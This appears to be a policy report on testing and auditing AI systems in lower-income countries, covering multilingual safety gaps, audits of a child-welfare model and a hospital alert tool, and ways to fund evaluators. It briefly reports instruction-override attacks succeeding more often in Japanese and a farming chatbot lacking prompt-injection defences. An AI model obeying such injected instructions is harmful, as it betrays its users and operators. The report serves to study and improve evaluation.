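There is little direct evidence either way. The network's multilingual test has not been repeated, so nobody can compare how two generations of models respond to the same prompts. *AfriGuard*, published in October 2026, still found lower refusal rates in most African languages with the standard evaluator, but results from its other evaluator leave the size of the gap uncertain.

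The South Korean institute found in July 2025 that larger models usually passed more agent tasks than smaller ones, although one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version. This hints that better models may be safer, but it is weak evidence about languages because the institute compared models by size rather than age and relied on automated graders.

A narrowing gap between a model's English and Yoruba scores could also mislead. Once the model gets nearly every question right in English, any progress in Yoruba narrows the gap, even if harder questions would reveal a large difference. Evaluators would need to run both the old test, to compare with earlier results, and a harder one, with native speakers checking the graders each time.

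### Do missing evaluators cause the gaps?

The joint exercises can't show whether models are worse in some languages because few people test them there. A language could appear in the results only if it had at least one grader, so there are no results from languages without evaluators to compare with the rest. Telugu and Hindi were included because staff in Canada and Singapore could work in them.

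The results don't fit this explanation either. Japan's institute co-led the February exercise, yet attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 64 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26 per cent in English. In July, Model A passed fewer tasks in Korean than in Kiswahili.

A shortage of digital text could explain both poor model performance and limited evaluation in a language, since it makes the language harder for a model to learn and leaves evaluators with less material for building tests. Developers may also put less effort into languages whose speakers bring in little revenue. In either case, hiring more evaluators would show where models perform poorly but might not improve their performance.

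Local testing has a much clearer effect on measurement than on safety. Without Kiswahili speakers to check the answers, the Kenyan team could not have discovered that the automated graders were wrong about two tasks in five. To find out whether local testing also makes models safer, researchers could choose several languages with similar amounts of digital text, publish regular test results for half of them, and see whether the next versions of the models improved more in those languages.

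## Case reports: audits of deployed systems

Published audits of AI systems in use are rare in poorer countries. In July 2026 the Eticas Foundation counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. In the foundation's paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody has to pay for them, and that funders could change this by making independent evaluation a condition of their money. The paper's cases show that even a small audit can find serious faults, but they are weaker evidence about why so few audits take place.

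### What the count includes

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count only second- and third-party audits that examine a system's training data, behaviour or effects. They exclude journalism, advocacy, lists of algorithms and national readiness assessments.

By their strictest count, there are roughly ten to fifteen audits, but they name only six published works that they clearly treat as audits. One is their own audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital tool. Three are academic studies of commercial face and speech recognition services in India. For the fifth, a University of Buenos Aires laboratory audited a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta. It worked from the published method and found that the training data were contaminated. The sixth came from a lawsuit over facial recognition in Buenos Aires. The system could legally search only for people on a list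 of fugitives, but court-ordered experts found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on it. A judge declared the system unconstitutional.

The larger total also includes lighter assessments, and it depends on how one counts them. GobLab in Chile has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models, and Eticas assessed thirteen systems with Germany's GIZ. The paper lists eleven published works if each of these sets counts as one. If each system counts separately, the total is at least 22 without the GIZ assessments and 35 with them.

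The count also misses some work. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), by the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, used one method to assess ten government systems in Latin America. The organisation had already compared case studies from four countries. These studies rely heavily on documents, but so does a Colombian analysis that the Eticas paper includes. Some of the missing work is in medical journals. *Beyond technology*, for example, analysed 122,703 alarms from Robot Laura at a hospital complex, though it is unclear how independent the study was. All these omissions are Latin American, so they give no reason to doubt the Eticas paper's finding of no fully published audits in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

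The figure of 234 comes from *Algorithmic Discrimination in Latin American Welfare States* (Smart, 2024), so it is two years older than the "summer 2026" date the Eticas paper gives it. Dividing one count by the other would not give a rate of auditing, because they cover different regions and nobody knows how many of the 234 are still in use. Even in Chile, which has a public repository of state algorithms, the transparency council found gaps in what agencies disclose about systems that influence access to benefits and public services, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

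### The child-welfare model

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to find children whose rights were at risk. The model drew on 280 variables from sources such as school, census and criminal records, and its data set covered 3.9 million children. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices and suggested alerts for the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores.

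Eticas cannot name the country, but the system it describes is very probably Chile's Child Alert System. A case study by Derechos Digitales gives the same numbers of children and variables for the Chilean system, and Chilean officials told Derechos Digitales that Eticas had audited it with money from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). Eticas has not confirmed that the two systems are the same.

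The audit's most important finding is that the score estimates the chance that a child will enter a protection programme involving separation from the family, although officials described it as the child's risk of harm. The developers tried five targets and chose separation because the model could predict it best. Some children suffer serious abuse without being separated, because a judge decides against it or their case never reaches the agency. The model therefore directs caseworkers to children who resemble those in past case files.

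The model's headline measure was an AUC, or "area under the curve", of 0.94. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen child who was later separated a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on where the ministry sets the threshold for an alert. At the threshold in use, the model flagged 73 per cent of the children who were later separated.

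Separation affected about 3 children in 1,000. For a million children, that gives:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later separated | 2,190 | 810 | 3,000 |
| Not separated | 47,810 | 949,190 | 997,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two measures are compatible because a child can score higher than most others and still fall below the threshold. Suppose the 73 per cent whom the model caught outranked, on average, 98 per cent of the children who were not separated. The 27 per cent whom it missed would then need to outrank only about 83 per cent of them to produce the reported AUC:

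*0.73 × 0.98 + 0.27 × 0.83 ≈ 0.94*

The rarity of separation does not inflate the AUC, contrary to what Galdon Clavell and Magaard say, because the AUC always compares a child who was separated with one who was not. Rarity does lower the share of alerts that are correct. Of the 50,000 alerts, only 2,190, or 4.4 per cent, would concern a child who was later separated. If separation affected 30 per cent of children and the model had the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 87 per cent of alerts would be correct, and the AUC would still be 0.94.

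Eticas recommended that the ministry tell caseworkers the detection rate instead of the AUC. This would warn them not to dismiss a child who has no alert. They would also need to know that about 22 of every 23 children with an alert would not be separated. Derechos Digitales notes that the developers of the Chilean system did not report its false-positive rate. A false alarm may do limited harm if it leads only to an offer of voluntary help, but some families could find an unexpected visit about their child's "risk" frightening or stigmatising.

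In Chile, the ministry may already have had the less favourable figure. The developers' 2019 report, which Derechos Digitales obtained through a transparency request, gave detection rates of about 69 to 78 per cent, depending on age, for a model covering all children. If this is the system Eticas audited, the audit's contribution was to show which figure mattered to the system's users.

Eticas also found that the model scored children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, although neither group was in the training data. The Chilean developers could not follow the older teenagers for two years before they turned 18, so they left them out. They assumed that the risks for this group were similar to those at 14 and 15.

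The model gave indigenous children higher predicted risks even though it did not use indigenous status as a variable. It predicted high risk for children who were citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children, many of whom had no national identification number and so were probably missing from the records. A child with a relative who had passed through the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to receive a high score.

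These ratios compare predictions, so they do not by themselves prove that the model was less accurate for any group. Separation may be more common in some groups. Eticas recommended measuring the model's effectiveness for each group, and recording indigenous and migrant status solely for that check.

### Robot Laura

Robot Laura alerts hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million patient visits at 40 Brazilian clinics and hospitals. It uses five sets of vital signs from a 24-hour period to estimate the patient's risk of dying in hospital. Each hospital's medical team helps choose the score that triggers an alert.

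Eticas's full audit is public as the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021). The auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff, reviewed how the company handled personal data and analysed 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. Their best-known result concerns positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who went on to die. Among patients aged 18 to 39, it was 67.9 per cent for men and 39.3 per cent for women. The report's tables give the numbers behind these percentages:

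| Patients aged 18–39 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 143 | 217 |
| Deaths | 20 (14.0%) | 12 (5.5%) |
| Flagged patients | 28 | 28 |
| Flagged patients who died | 19 | 11 |
| PPV | 67.9% | 39.3% |
| Deaths that Laura missed | 1 of 20 | 1 of 12 |
| Survivors whom Laura flagged | 9 of 123 (7.3%) | 17 of 205 (8.3%) |

With only 28 flagged patients of each sex, the size of the gap is very uncertain. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 54 percentage points.

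Most of the gap also comes from the different death rates. Laura made errors at similar rates for both sexes, but fewer of the young women died, so false alarms made up a larger share of the women's alerts. If the women had died at the men's rate, the same error rates would have given a PPV of about 64 per cent. The child-welfare model's alerts were mostly wrong for the same reason.

The report treats the women's low PPV as a sign that Laura may underestimate their risk, and Eticas recommended warning hospitals about this. But a low PPV means more false alarms, which suggests overestimation. Missed deaths would be evidence of underestimation, but Laura missed only one in each group. At ages 40 to 59, Laura missed 4 of 52 deaths among women and 2 of 60 among men, which is a better reason for concern, though the numbers are too small to settle the question.

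False alarms are hard to count in a working hospital. If an alert prompts a doctor to save a patient's life, the records show that Laura flagged the patient and the patient survived, which is also what they show after a false alarm.

Laura predicted death for 31.2 per cent of men and 26.2 per cent of women, about twice the rates at which they died. This overprediction kept missed deaths to 5 or 6 per cent but produced many false alarms. The alert threshold, a score of 0.069, was based more on how many patients the staff could attend to than on any medical boundary. The auditors advised explaining this to doctors, because patients scoring 0.068 and 0.070 have almost the same risk but only the second triggers an alert. They also recommended recalibrating the model and publishing its error rates for each group.

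### Who decides whether to publish

Eticas delivered the child-welfare report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the report was "suppressed" but give no reason. A third Eticas audit, of a government system that matched job seekers to vacancies, is also unreleased.

They attribute the different outcomes to the discretion of whoever paid. But if the Chilean officials' account is right, the IDB financed both the child-welfare audit and the Laura audit, so the funder's identity can't fully explain the difference. The child-welfare audit examined a ministry's own programme, while the Laura audit examined a private company's product. The ministry may have objected to publication, or the bank may have been less willing to embarrass a government than a company.

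Without the child-welfare report, the public cannot check whether the ministry followed any of the recommendations. Eticas assumes that the model is still running. In March 2026, Chile's official gazette cited a regulation on a tool for detecting risks to children (Diario Oficial, 2026), but the citation doesn't show whether the government still uses the model that Eticas examined.

Publication also allows outsiders to check the auditors. The weakness in the warning about young women is visible only because the IDB published the tables. If an unpublished audit contained a similar mistake, the ministry might change its system because of it.

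In addition to its report, the IDB issued an auditing guide, *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems*, in which Aránguiz Villagrán (2022) thanks Eticas for early discussions. A guide can make the next audit easier, but a bank or ministry can still decide not to commission it.

### The thirteen GIZ assessments

Between 2022 and 2026 Eticas and GIZ assessed thirteen systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific. The systems included a tool for identifying cashew disease in Ghana, a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a chatbot for finding government services in Kenya. Eticas calls these assessments "light-touch" and does not count them as audits.

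Each project began with a survey and a call to settle the scope. The assessors then examined the project's documents, and in many cases its code, data and models, before holding a detailed session with the developers and local experts. They looked for risks in five areas: bias, privacy, reliability, governance, and security and misuse. The developers received a report on the risks and possible remedies, with some follow-up.

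Most of the systems were at an early stage, when changes are easier to make. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended balancing men and women better in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. In Rwanda, they suggested adding population and construction data so that the risk maps would reflect changes in where people live. The developers of a crop-mapping system in the Indian state of Telangana needed to make it work better with poor photographs.

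The developers of a service that gives farming advice in Kenya and India had worked hard on accuracy, checking answers against prepared questions and having people review sensitive topics. But they had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document causes a model to ignore its instructions, and no plan for handling an AI failure. It was also unclear which of the organisations involved would be responsible if a farmer lost a crop because of bad advice.

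The assessments show that developers in these countries will cooperate with outside reviewers, at least when the agency funding the developers supports the review. They are weaker evidence that the reviews made the systems safer. Eticas reports finding risks in every system, but it has not published how many developers made the recommended changes.

The developers gained little by fixing the problems the audits found. A team that fixed every problem received no certificate, no advantage in bidding for government contracts and no better access to funding. Developers therefore had to weigh each fix against features that might attract users or the next grant. A funder could change this by holding back part of a grant until the developer has dealt with the most serious problems.

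### Demand or capacity?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that capacity follows paid demand, based partly on their own projects. Each project took place because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for it once. Small teams completed the work despite poor data and limited budgets.

Older industries have been cited as precedents. American securities laws in the 1930s created steady work for financial auditors. The Equator Principles, which banks adopted in 2003, require borrowers to assess a project's environmental and social effects, and a profession then grew up to carry out those assessments. Clinical trial registrations tripled within two years after medical journal editors began requiring them for publication.

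These examples show that a requirement can create a lot of work for auditors if someone enforces it. A weaker rule may not, because auditors can't build a business on customers who ignore the law. The Eticas paper reports that fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered by New York City's law on automated hiring tools published an audit.

Índice Latam reports that GobLab, a laboratory at Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, sought money from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) for a project on ethical algorithms that began in 2020. Chilean agencies have since used the university's help. At an event reported by Chile's finance ministry, the Ministerio de Hacienda, an official from the social security institute said his team had worked with the university to measure bias in a predictive model. Funding may well have increased the amount of evaluation, but some of the skills already existed,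 because GobLab had helped to build the Child Alert model in 2018 and 2019. This also raises a question about independence, since the same small group both builds and assesses models for the state.

Other cases fit the argument less well. Amnesty International had money and experienced staff when it tried to audit a welfare system in Telangana, but the authorities refused it access. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups sued, and a court forced an examination of the facial recognition system. Funding matters, but an auditor may also need a legal right to see the system. The costs are also uncertain. Eticas says its projects were cheap but publishes no prices. It credits the low cost partly to having done several hundred audits and assessments, experience that a new local team would not have.

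The paper also argues that the AI safety institutes won't fill the gap, but its account of them contains errors. It says they deal only with frontier models and dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and election interference, but the international network's joint tests in 2025 covered fraud, privacy and leaks of sensitive information, and included Kiswahili, Telugu and other languages. It also presents the *International AI Safety Report* as the network's first report. That report is a separate publication led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the paper's own reference list credits it to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

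These corrections do not change the main point. The joint exercises tested models in controlled conditions, and none examined how people were affected when a hospital or welfare office used one.

### Five conditions for funders

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to write independent evaluation into grants, loans and contracts. To their knowledge, none of the roughly dozen institutions that provide most dedicated funding for AI in development does so, and the World Bank's environmental and social safeguards do not mention AI. They propose five conditions:

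- An independent evaluator examines each system from design through use. The amount of work depends on the system's power over people, and the project's budget covers it.
- The evaluation looks at a system's effects on people, not at the model, and checks its findings against what local experts and affected communities know.
- Funders include AI risks in their existing checks on applicants and in their impact evaluations.
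- The contract guarantees publication before anyone knows the findings.
- Funders pay for open methods and tests that work with any company's model.

Eticas would benefit from such rules, because its commercial arm sells audits and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The paper discloses both facts. It responds to the conflict of interest by arguing that the methods should be open and that no single organisation could do all the work. That is reasonable, but its claims that audits are cheap and that Eticas is the only organisation working consistently across these regions need independent evidence.

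Small grantees might also struggle with the extra work. The paper proposes matching the evaluation to the stakes and including its cost in the grant. This would help, but the paper sets no thresholds or prices. If a charity has $50,000 to test a crop-advice chatbot, a $10,000 assessment would take a fifth of its money unless the funder increased the grant. The same assessment would be a small expense in a national child-welfare programme, where a mistake could do much more harm.

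Conditions from foreign funders could impose rich countries' ideas of harm and good practice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge this danger and say that people in the countries concerned must build and control the capacity to evaluate. They also note that GIZ and Eticas developed their method with partners in Africa and the Asia-Pacific. But none of the five conditions requires local control. A funder could meet all five by hiring a firm in London to apply a European checklist in Nairobi. Requiring local organisations to lead the work would address this more directly.

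Someone would still have to carry out the evaluations. According to the paper, the number of evaluators will grow with the amount of paid work, and published templates make each new assessment cheaper. This may be true over ten years, but in the first year a sudden requirement might mainly produce superficial reviews or work for foreign firms. Funders could reduce the problem by starting with the systems that have the most power over people and pairing experienced auditors with local teams.

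Compulsory publication is probably the hardest condition to secure. Eticas had broad access to sensitive records on 3.9 million children under a confidentiality agreement, and a ministry might refuse such access if the findings had to be published. The contract could protect personal data and allow time to fix security flaws before publication. A government that still refused would lose the funding, so the condition would work best where the funder is paying for much of the system and is prepared to withdraw its money.

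## Comparisons of funding models and proposals for reform

Reformers disagree about who should test AI systems in poorer countries and who should pay. They have proposed national institutes, regional institutes, tests shared by several countries, and a market in which companies buy audits. By a rough estimate, one regional institute could run basic tests in 25 languages for about $1.5 million a year, while 25 national teams would cost about $8.2 million. The World Bank and many governments would rather put electricity, skills and useful applications first. Health and climate funds offer some guidance, but nobody has yet shown which way of funding AI capacity works best in these countries.

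### Nine international funds

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford paper, compares nine funds to work out how low- and lower-middle-income countries could pay for data, algorithms and computing. It uses a "most-different systems" design, which means choosing cases with little in common and looking for features they share. For example, if a vaccine fund and a climate fund both work well and both use independent reviewers, something peculiar to vaccines can't explain why both work.

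The paper identifies five features of the more effective funds:

- Several groups share the decisions, and independent experts review proposals. No contributor should hold more than 20 per cent of the votes.
- Recipient countries set the priorities.
- Donors commit money for three to five years, and the fund keeps a year's spending in reserve.
- The fund measures results and revises its measures as it learns.
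- Audits, conflict-of-interest rules and protection for whistleblowers guard against misuse.

The design works best when all the cases share a clear outcome, but these funds have no common measure of success. AIDS deaths fell by 73 per cent between 2002 and 2023 in countries that the Global Fund supports, whereas the Adaptation Fund counts approved projects. The paper's annexes rate each fund's performance in short phrases, and the table simplifies two of these ratings.

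| Fund | Money | Balance of influence | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) | $55.4 billion so far | Donors dominate | Steady |
| Gavi (vaccines) | $21 billion so far | Favours donors | Steady |
| Global Environment Facility | $21 billion | Favours donors | Unsteady |
| Green Climate Fund | $10 billion initially | Uneven | Unsteady |
| Just Transition Transaction (South Africa's energy) | $8.5 billion pledged | Favours donors | Unsteady |
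| Global Financing Facility (health of women, children and adolescents) | $2.6 billion | Donors set priorities | Unsteady |
| Global Infrastructure Facility | $1.2 billion | Developing countries represented | Steady |
| Adaptation Fund (climate) | $923 million | Balanced | Unsteady |
| UN Technology Bank | About $40 million a year | Balanced | Unsteady |

Three of the nine funds give developing countries a fair share of influence, and one of those three has steady funding, compared with two of the other six. On these ratings, sharing power is unrelated to steady funding. The Global Fund has received the most money and has some of the best-documented results, even though donors dominate it. Velasco and colleagues suggest that a fund's design may matter more than its size, but they call this a hypothesis and say that their method doesn't allow statistical generalisation. Nine cases are also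 too few to show that a 20 per cent limit on votes works better than a 30 per cent limit.

The paper also describes two common problems with funds: companies can gain too much influence, and a fund can depend on too few donors. Its evidence for both is thin. Its example of company influence is that more than 80 per cent of one leading COVID-19 vaccine went to rich countries through direct deals in the first year of vaccination, but those countries could have outbid everyone else regardless of who sat on Gavi's board. Its example of a narrow donor base is that 50 donors gave 92 per cent of the money in one Global Fund round. Fifty is a large number of donors, so the share from the largest few would be more informative.

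Anyone applying these lessons to evaluation would need to adapt them. The Oxford framework is about building AI and leaves skilled staff for separate study, although salaries are the largest cost of a testing team. Under it, approved programmes would receive initial funding for about 12 months, then face a review before receiving more. This may suit a computing project, but a good engineer might not leave a permanent job for one year of guaranteed pay. Linking payments to results is also risky, because a team that earned more for finding more faults might report trivial ones. Paying teams to publish tests on an agreed schedule would be safer.

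The Adaptation Fund is the most useful model. A panel checks that a national institution can manage money properly, and the fund then pays that institution directly. The fund has approved 183 local projects in 54 countries this way, though some institutions lacked the capacity to do the work well. An AI fund could approve a university laboratory once and then support it for years. The Adaptation Fund also shows that levies, which the UN has considered as a source of money for AI, can be an unreliable source of income. It originally received 2 per cent of the proceeds of a carbon-credit scheme, but that income became unreliable when the carbon market declined.

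### Medicines regulators

Medicines regulators are a closer comparison, because they also judge products often designed by foreign companies. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national regulators on a four-level scale and helps them improve. The scale covers laboratory testing, inspections, clinical trials and the monitoring of side effects. In 2018 Tanzania's regulator became the first in Africa to reach level three, which indicates a stable and well-functioning system, and Ghana's followed in 2020.

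These grades show that lower-income countries can build competent technical regulators with outside support, but not how much of the improvement was due to WHO. They measure a regulator's systems rather than how many harmful medicines it keeps off the market.

WHO also shares its assessments of some medicines with national regulators, so a small country can avoid repeating all the work and still make its own decisions. The same arrangement would be harder for AI because a developer can change a chatbot overnight, while a medicine's formula stays the same between batches. Medicines regulators can also ban a product and charge its manufacturer fees, while most AI evaluators can do neither.

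### What governments asked for at the UN

In September 2026, developing countries asked the UN mainly for technology, skills and a say in AI rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main statements. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister backed the proposed capacity-building fund and the UN's dialogue on AI governance. She also linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. South Africa wanted African countries to help write the rules, and Türkiye called for a UN convention.

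Other governments worried more about restrictions. Nigeria's vice-president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India defended each country's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them.

In the quoted passages, no government asks for money to test AI systems. The passages are short extracts from long speeches, so the governments may have raised the subject elsewhere. Two rich countries, Finland and Norway, made the clearest call for testing that week. They appealed for tests before release and for independent evaluation, and 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch.

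The statements suggest that a proposal for testing would be more popular as part of a wider package. A minister who wants affordable AI in Bangla might welcome a team that can tell which products work in Bangla, but might resist a foreign safety requirement that delays those products.

### National, regional and shared testing

This comparison of the costs of three arrangements assumes 25 countries with one language each, and tests of twelve released models a year with 2,000 prompts in each language. It uses the same prices as the estimate of about $385,000 a year for the eight-person team, which are $37,500 a person for salaries and offices and about $28,000 a language for the tests.

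| Arrangement | Staff | Salaries and offices | Tests | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 national teams | 8 in each country | $7.5 million | $0.7 million | $8.2 million |
| One regional institute | 20 | $0.75 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Shared tests | 8 in a lead institute and 2 in each country | $2.2 million | $0.7 million | $2.9 million |

These estimates cover basic tests in local languages and exclude expensive agent tests and audits of deployed systems. A regional institute would probably also have to pay more to attract people from several countries. If its average pay were $60,000 instead of $30,000, its total cost would rise to about $2.2 million.

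**A national institute in each country** would give each government staff who answer to it and can act quickly. They could examine a ministry's records, help write contracts and repeat a test whenever a supplier changed its product. India and Kenya already have institutes, and India's insistence at the UN on national control fits this approach. Dias also sees a role for government institutes but warns that many public agencies lack the money and expertise to do all the testing themselves.

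An eight-person team in each of the 92 vulnerable countries the UN intends its fund to help would cost about $35 million a year. A fund of $1 billion or more could afford this, but the teams would need 736 evaluators, and the smallest countries could not spare eight specialists each. A government could start with two or three people at a university instead, which would cost less but leave little time for difficult audits.

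Existing budgets are a poor guide to what a new institute would need. Dias puts the initial allocations for trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $36.5 million for Canada's institute in 2025. The Canadian figure appears to be the institute's whole five-year budget in US dollars, so the Indian and Brazilian figures may cover several years too.

A national institute's priorities can also change with its government's. The Centre for Communication Governance warns that the worldwide shift from safety towards innovation could be especially harmful in countries where bias and low digital literacy remain serious problems. It recommends involving people from outside government in running these institutes, which could make it harder for ministers to suppress unfavourable results.

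A regional institute could hire specialists who would not have enough work in a single small country. It would also suit evaluation in languages spoken in several countries, such as Kiswahili and Hausa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI Safety Institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual African Union forum on AI safety. It reports that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

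Segun and colleagues also write that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya had joined the international network of such institutes in 2024. Their agenda has since made some progress. The Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun and several of his co-authors work, jointly leads the new safety hub in Cape Town. The hub could grow into a regional institute if it hired engineers and served countries beyond South Africa. Adan co-wrote the African agenda and the Oxford paper and led the study of African evaluators' roles, so their similar recommendations are not independent evidence.

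Governments might struggle to agree on who hosts the institute, who pays and whose languages get priority. A regional body also has no automatic right to see a national ministry's records. Some countries bar personal data from leaving, according to Dias, which would make it hard to audit a health system from a central office. Each country could have a small local team to handle sensitive data, while the regional institute supplies methods and specialists.

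In a more modest example from Southeast Asia, AI Singapore built SEA-HELM, a benchmark for several of the region's languages, without a treaty or a new institution. But because Singapore, a rich country, led the work, its neighbours have a useful test but may not have gained the staff to build the next one.

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) proposes much more spending on regional infrastructure, with at least one shared centre in each region that has no fewer than 10,000 high-end graphics processors and offers cheap processor time to the least developed countries. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, 10,000 processors would cost $219 million a year. Such a centre could run the eight-person testing team's annual allowance of 1,000 processor-hours in six minutes. It might be a good investment for building models, but would be hard to justify for testing alone. The Fudan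 University report's plans for model procurement guidelines and for training regulators would help evaluators more.

**Shared testing with specialised roles** falls between the other two arrangements in cost. Each country would contribute what it does best, as Adan and two colleagues advised the international network in 2024. Every model would undergo the same test.

Large tests are quite cheap when several countries share the cost. Dias cites Stanford's HELM project, which tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. It spent $38,001 on closed models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. At $2.50 an hour, that time would cost about $49,000 more, bringing the average to about $2,900 a model. Ten institutes splitting the total could each pay less than $9,000 for the full results.

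Critics worry that the institute with the computers would control the results. With the code and a little money, each country could repeat its own part of the evaluation, as Japan and Australia did in February 2025. Each country's two employees would have time for this if it were part of their job.

### Standards, accreditation and paid audits

A market for AI assurance could support evaluators without permanent aid. Dias, writing for Partnership on AI, recommends that governments first decide which risks matter in their country, then set rules or standards for testing, train people and accredit the organisations that do the testing. Companies would pay for many of the tests. Partnership on AI's advisers on assurance include technology companies and firms that sell assurance, so some of them would benefit from a larger market.

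Regulation already creates some demand for AI assurance. One practitioner told Dias that in developing countries it is mainly companies with international clients that buy assurance, and that they do so because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. Brazil's proposed AI law would require risk and impact assessments and let regulators accredit the people who carry them out. This could create steady work in a large middle-income country.

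Singapore's AI Assurance Pilot in 2025 suggests how such a market might begin. It paired 17 organisations that use AI in ten industries with 16 testing specialists. One pair was a Taiwanese recruitment company and an assurance firm based in Canada and Sweden. The pilot adapted testing standards to local requirements, but it also showed how easily the work can go to firms from rich countries.

There is no reliable estimate of what this model would cost a poorer country, because auditors rarely publish their prices. The government would have to pay for accreditation and enforcement, and businesses would have to pay for the audits. If an assessment cost $10,000, an eight-person firm with $300,000 in annual salaries and office costs would need 30 clients a year to break even, and a small country might not have 30 organisations that could afford an assessment.

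Strict standards could also shut out local evaluators who lack internationally recognised credentials, as Dias warns. Some practitioners interviewed suggested that standards should focus on expertise and openness about methods rather than prescribe particular tests. An accreditation body could accept a record of good published work in place of a foreign certificate. This would be fairer, but judging published work takes more skill than checking a certificate.

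Where technical tests are too difficult, Dias suggests starting with checks on how an organisation manages AI. These are cheaper and may uncover obvious failings, such as having nobody responsible for complaints. But if a government required nothing more, assessors would be selling reviews of paperwork without testing the AI systems themselves.

Tattle, an Indian nonprofit, takes a participatory approach that is closer to real testing. It brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities to write about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. A market would need to reward this work too, or companies might buy a generic English test and machine-translate it.

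### Deployment, skills and computing first

One argument for putting deployment first is that delaying it for more testing could lead to deaths, because a village clinic without a doctor may have to choose between an imperfect diagnostic tool and no diagnosis at all. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could make a meaningful difference to productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies. Generative AI puts only 4.5 per cent of jobs in these economies at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in rich countries.

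The Bank advises countries to adopt available tools, adapt them to local conditions and move towards advanced AI over time. It also wants them to invest in basics. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet connection. A finance minister could reasonably want to connect the schools before funding AI. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that large AI investments can take money from health and education, and that the technology may become cheaper if countries wait.

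The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) defines "small AI" as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. Its examples include phone apps that identify crop pests and handheld devices that screen for tuberculosis without a constant connection. The Bank's president, Ajay Banga, told NDTV at Davos that if the debate stayed focused on large Western systems, "we will lose hearts and minds of emerging markets".

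AI tools that need little computing power can still do serious harm, for example if a tuberculosis scanner misses patients. A fault may also be harder to correct on thousands of devices that are rarely online. But a model that runs on a phone will also run on an evaluator's laptop, so it should be cheap to test. The Bank claims that lightweight AI tutors have produced gains comparable to an extra year of schooling, but its brief doesn't cite a study. An education minister would need to see that evidence before buying such a tutor.

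The World Bank differs from advocates of testing institutes mainly over what to pay for first. It says that many pilots are under way and that the harder task is finding out which ones work, and it asks for clearer rules on procurement and evaluation. It would start with voluntary industry standards and use existing laws when those fail. On its page for the *World Development Report 2026* (2026), it adds that voluntary standards need effective public oversight.

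Deployment budgets could easily include some testing. A press release in European Business Magazine (2025) announced an Alliance for Inclusive AI, which hopes to raise $100 million and reach 100 million people by 2030. Testing is not among the alliance's six areas of work. Two per cent of the $100 million would pay for five eight-person testing teams for a year.

### Governments wary of global control

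Several governments fear that global AI rules would protect the countries already in the lead. A required safety test that keeps dangerous products off the market can also keep out new companies that can't afford it. A UN body would have to satisfy both countries that sell AI and countries that buy it, so it could be slow to act or reluctant to publish an embarrassing result. National control lets a country decide which risks it will accept and change course without waiting for other countries.

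The governments that hold these views object to different things. The United States has rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that government control of innovation gives some people power over what everyone else may create, and promised not to regulate in advance. Pakistan warned about a few countries or companies controlling access. India and Nigeria want room to pursue their own development. Jahangir and Hendrix quote no statement from a poorer country that rejects a role for the UN as such.

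If governments act alone, small countries have little influence over foreign developers, and each government would have to pay for work that others were already doing. Cai and Guan expect developing countries to cooperate on particular problems, such as affordable computing or local-language data, and to choose whichever forum suits each one. This would let India and Nigeria share a test without accepting a common regulator. But Cai and Guan concede that most cooperation of this kind has produced declarations and working groups, with little joint funding or purchasing.

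Avoiding the UN could also leave many countries with no say in AI governance. Dias cites a 2024 UN survey of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly developing countries, took part in none.

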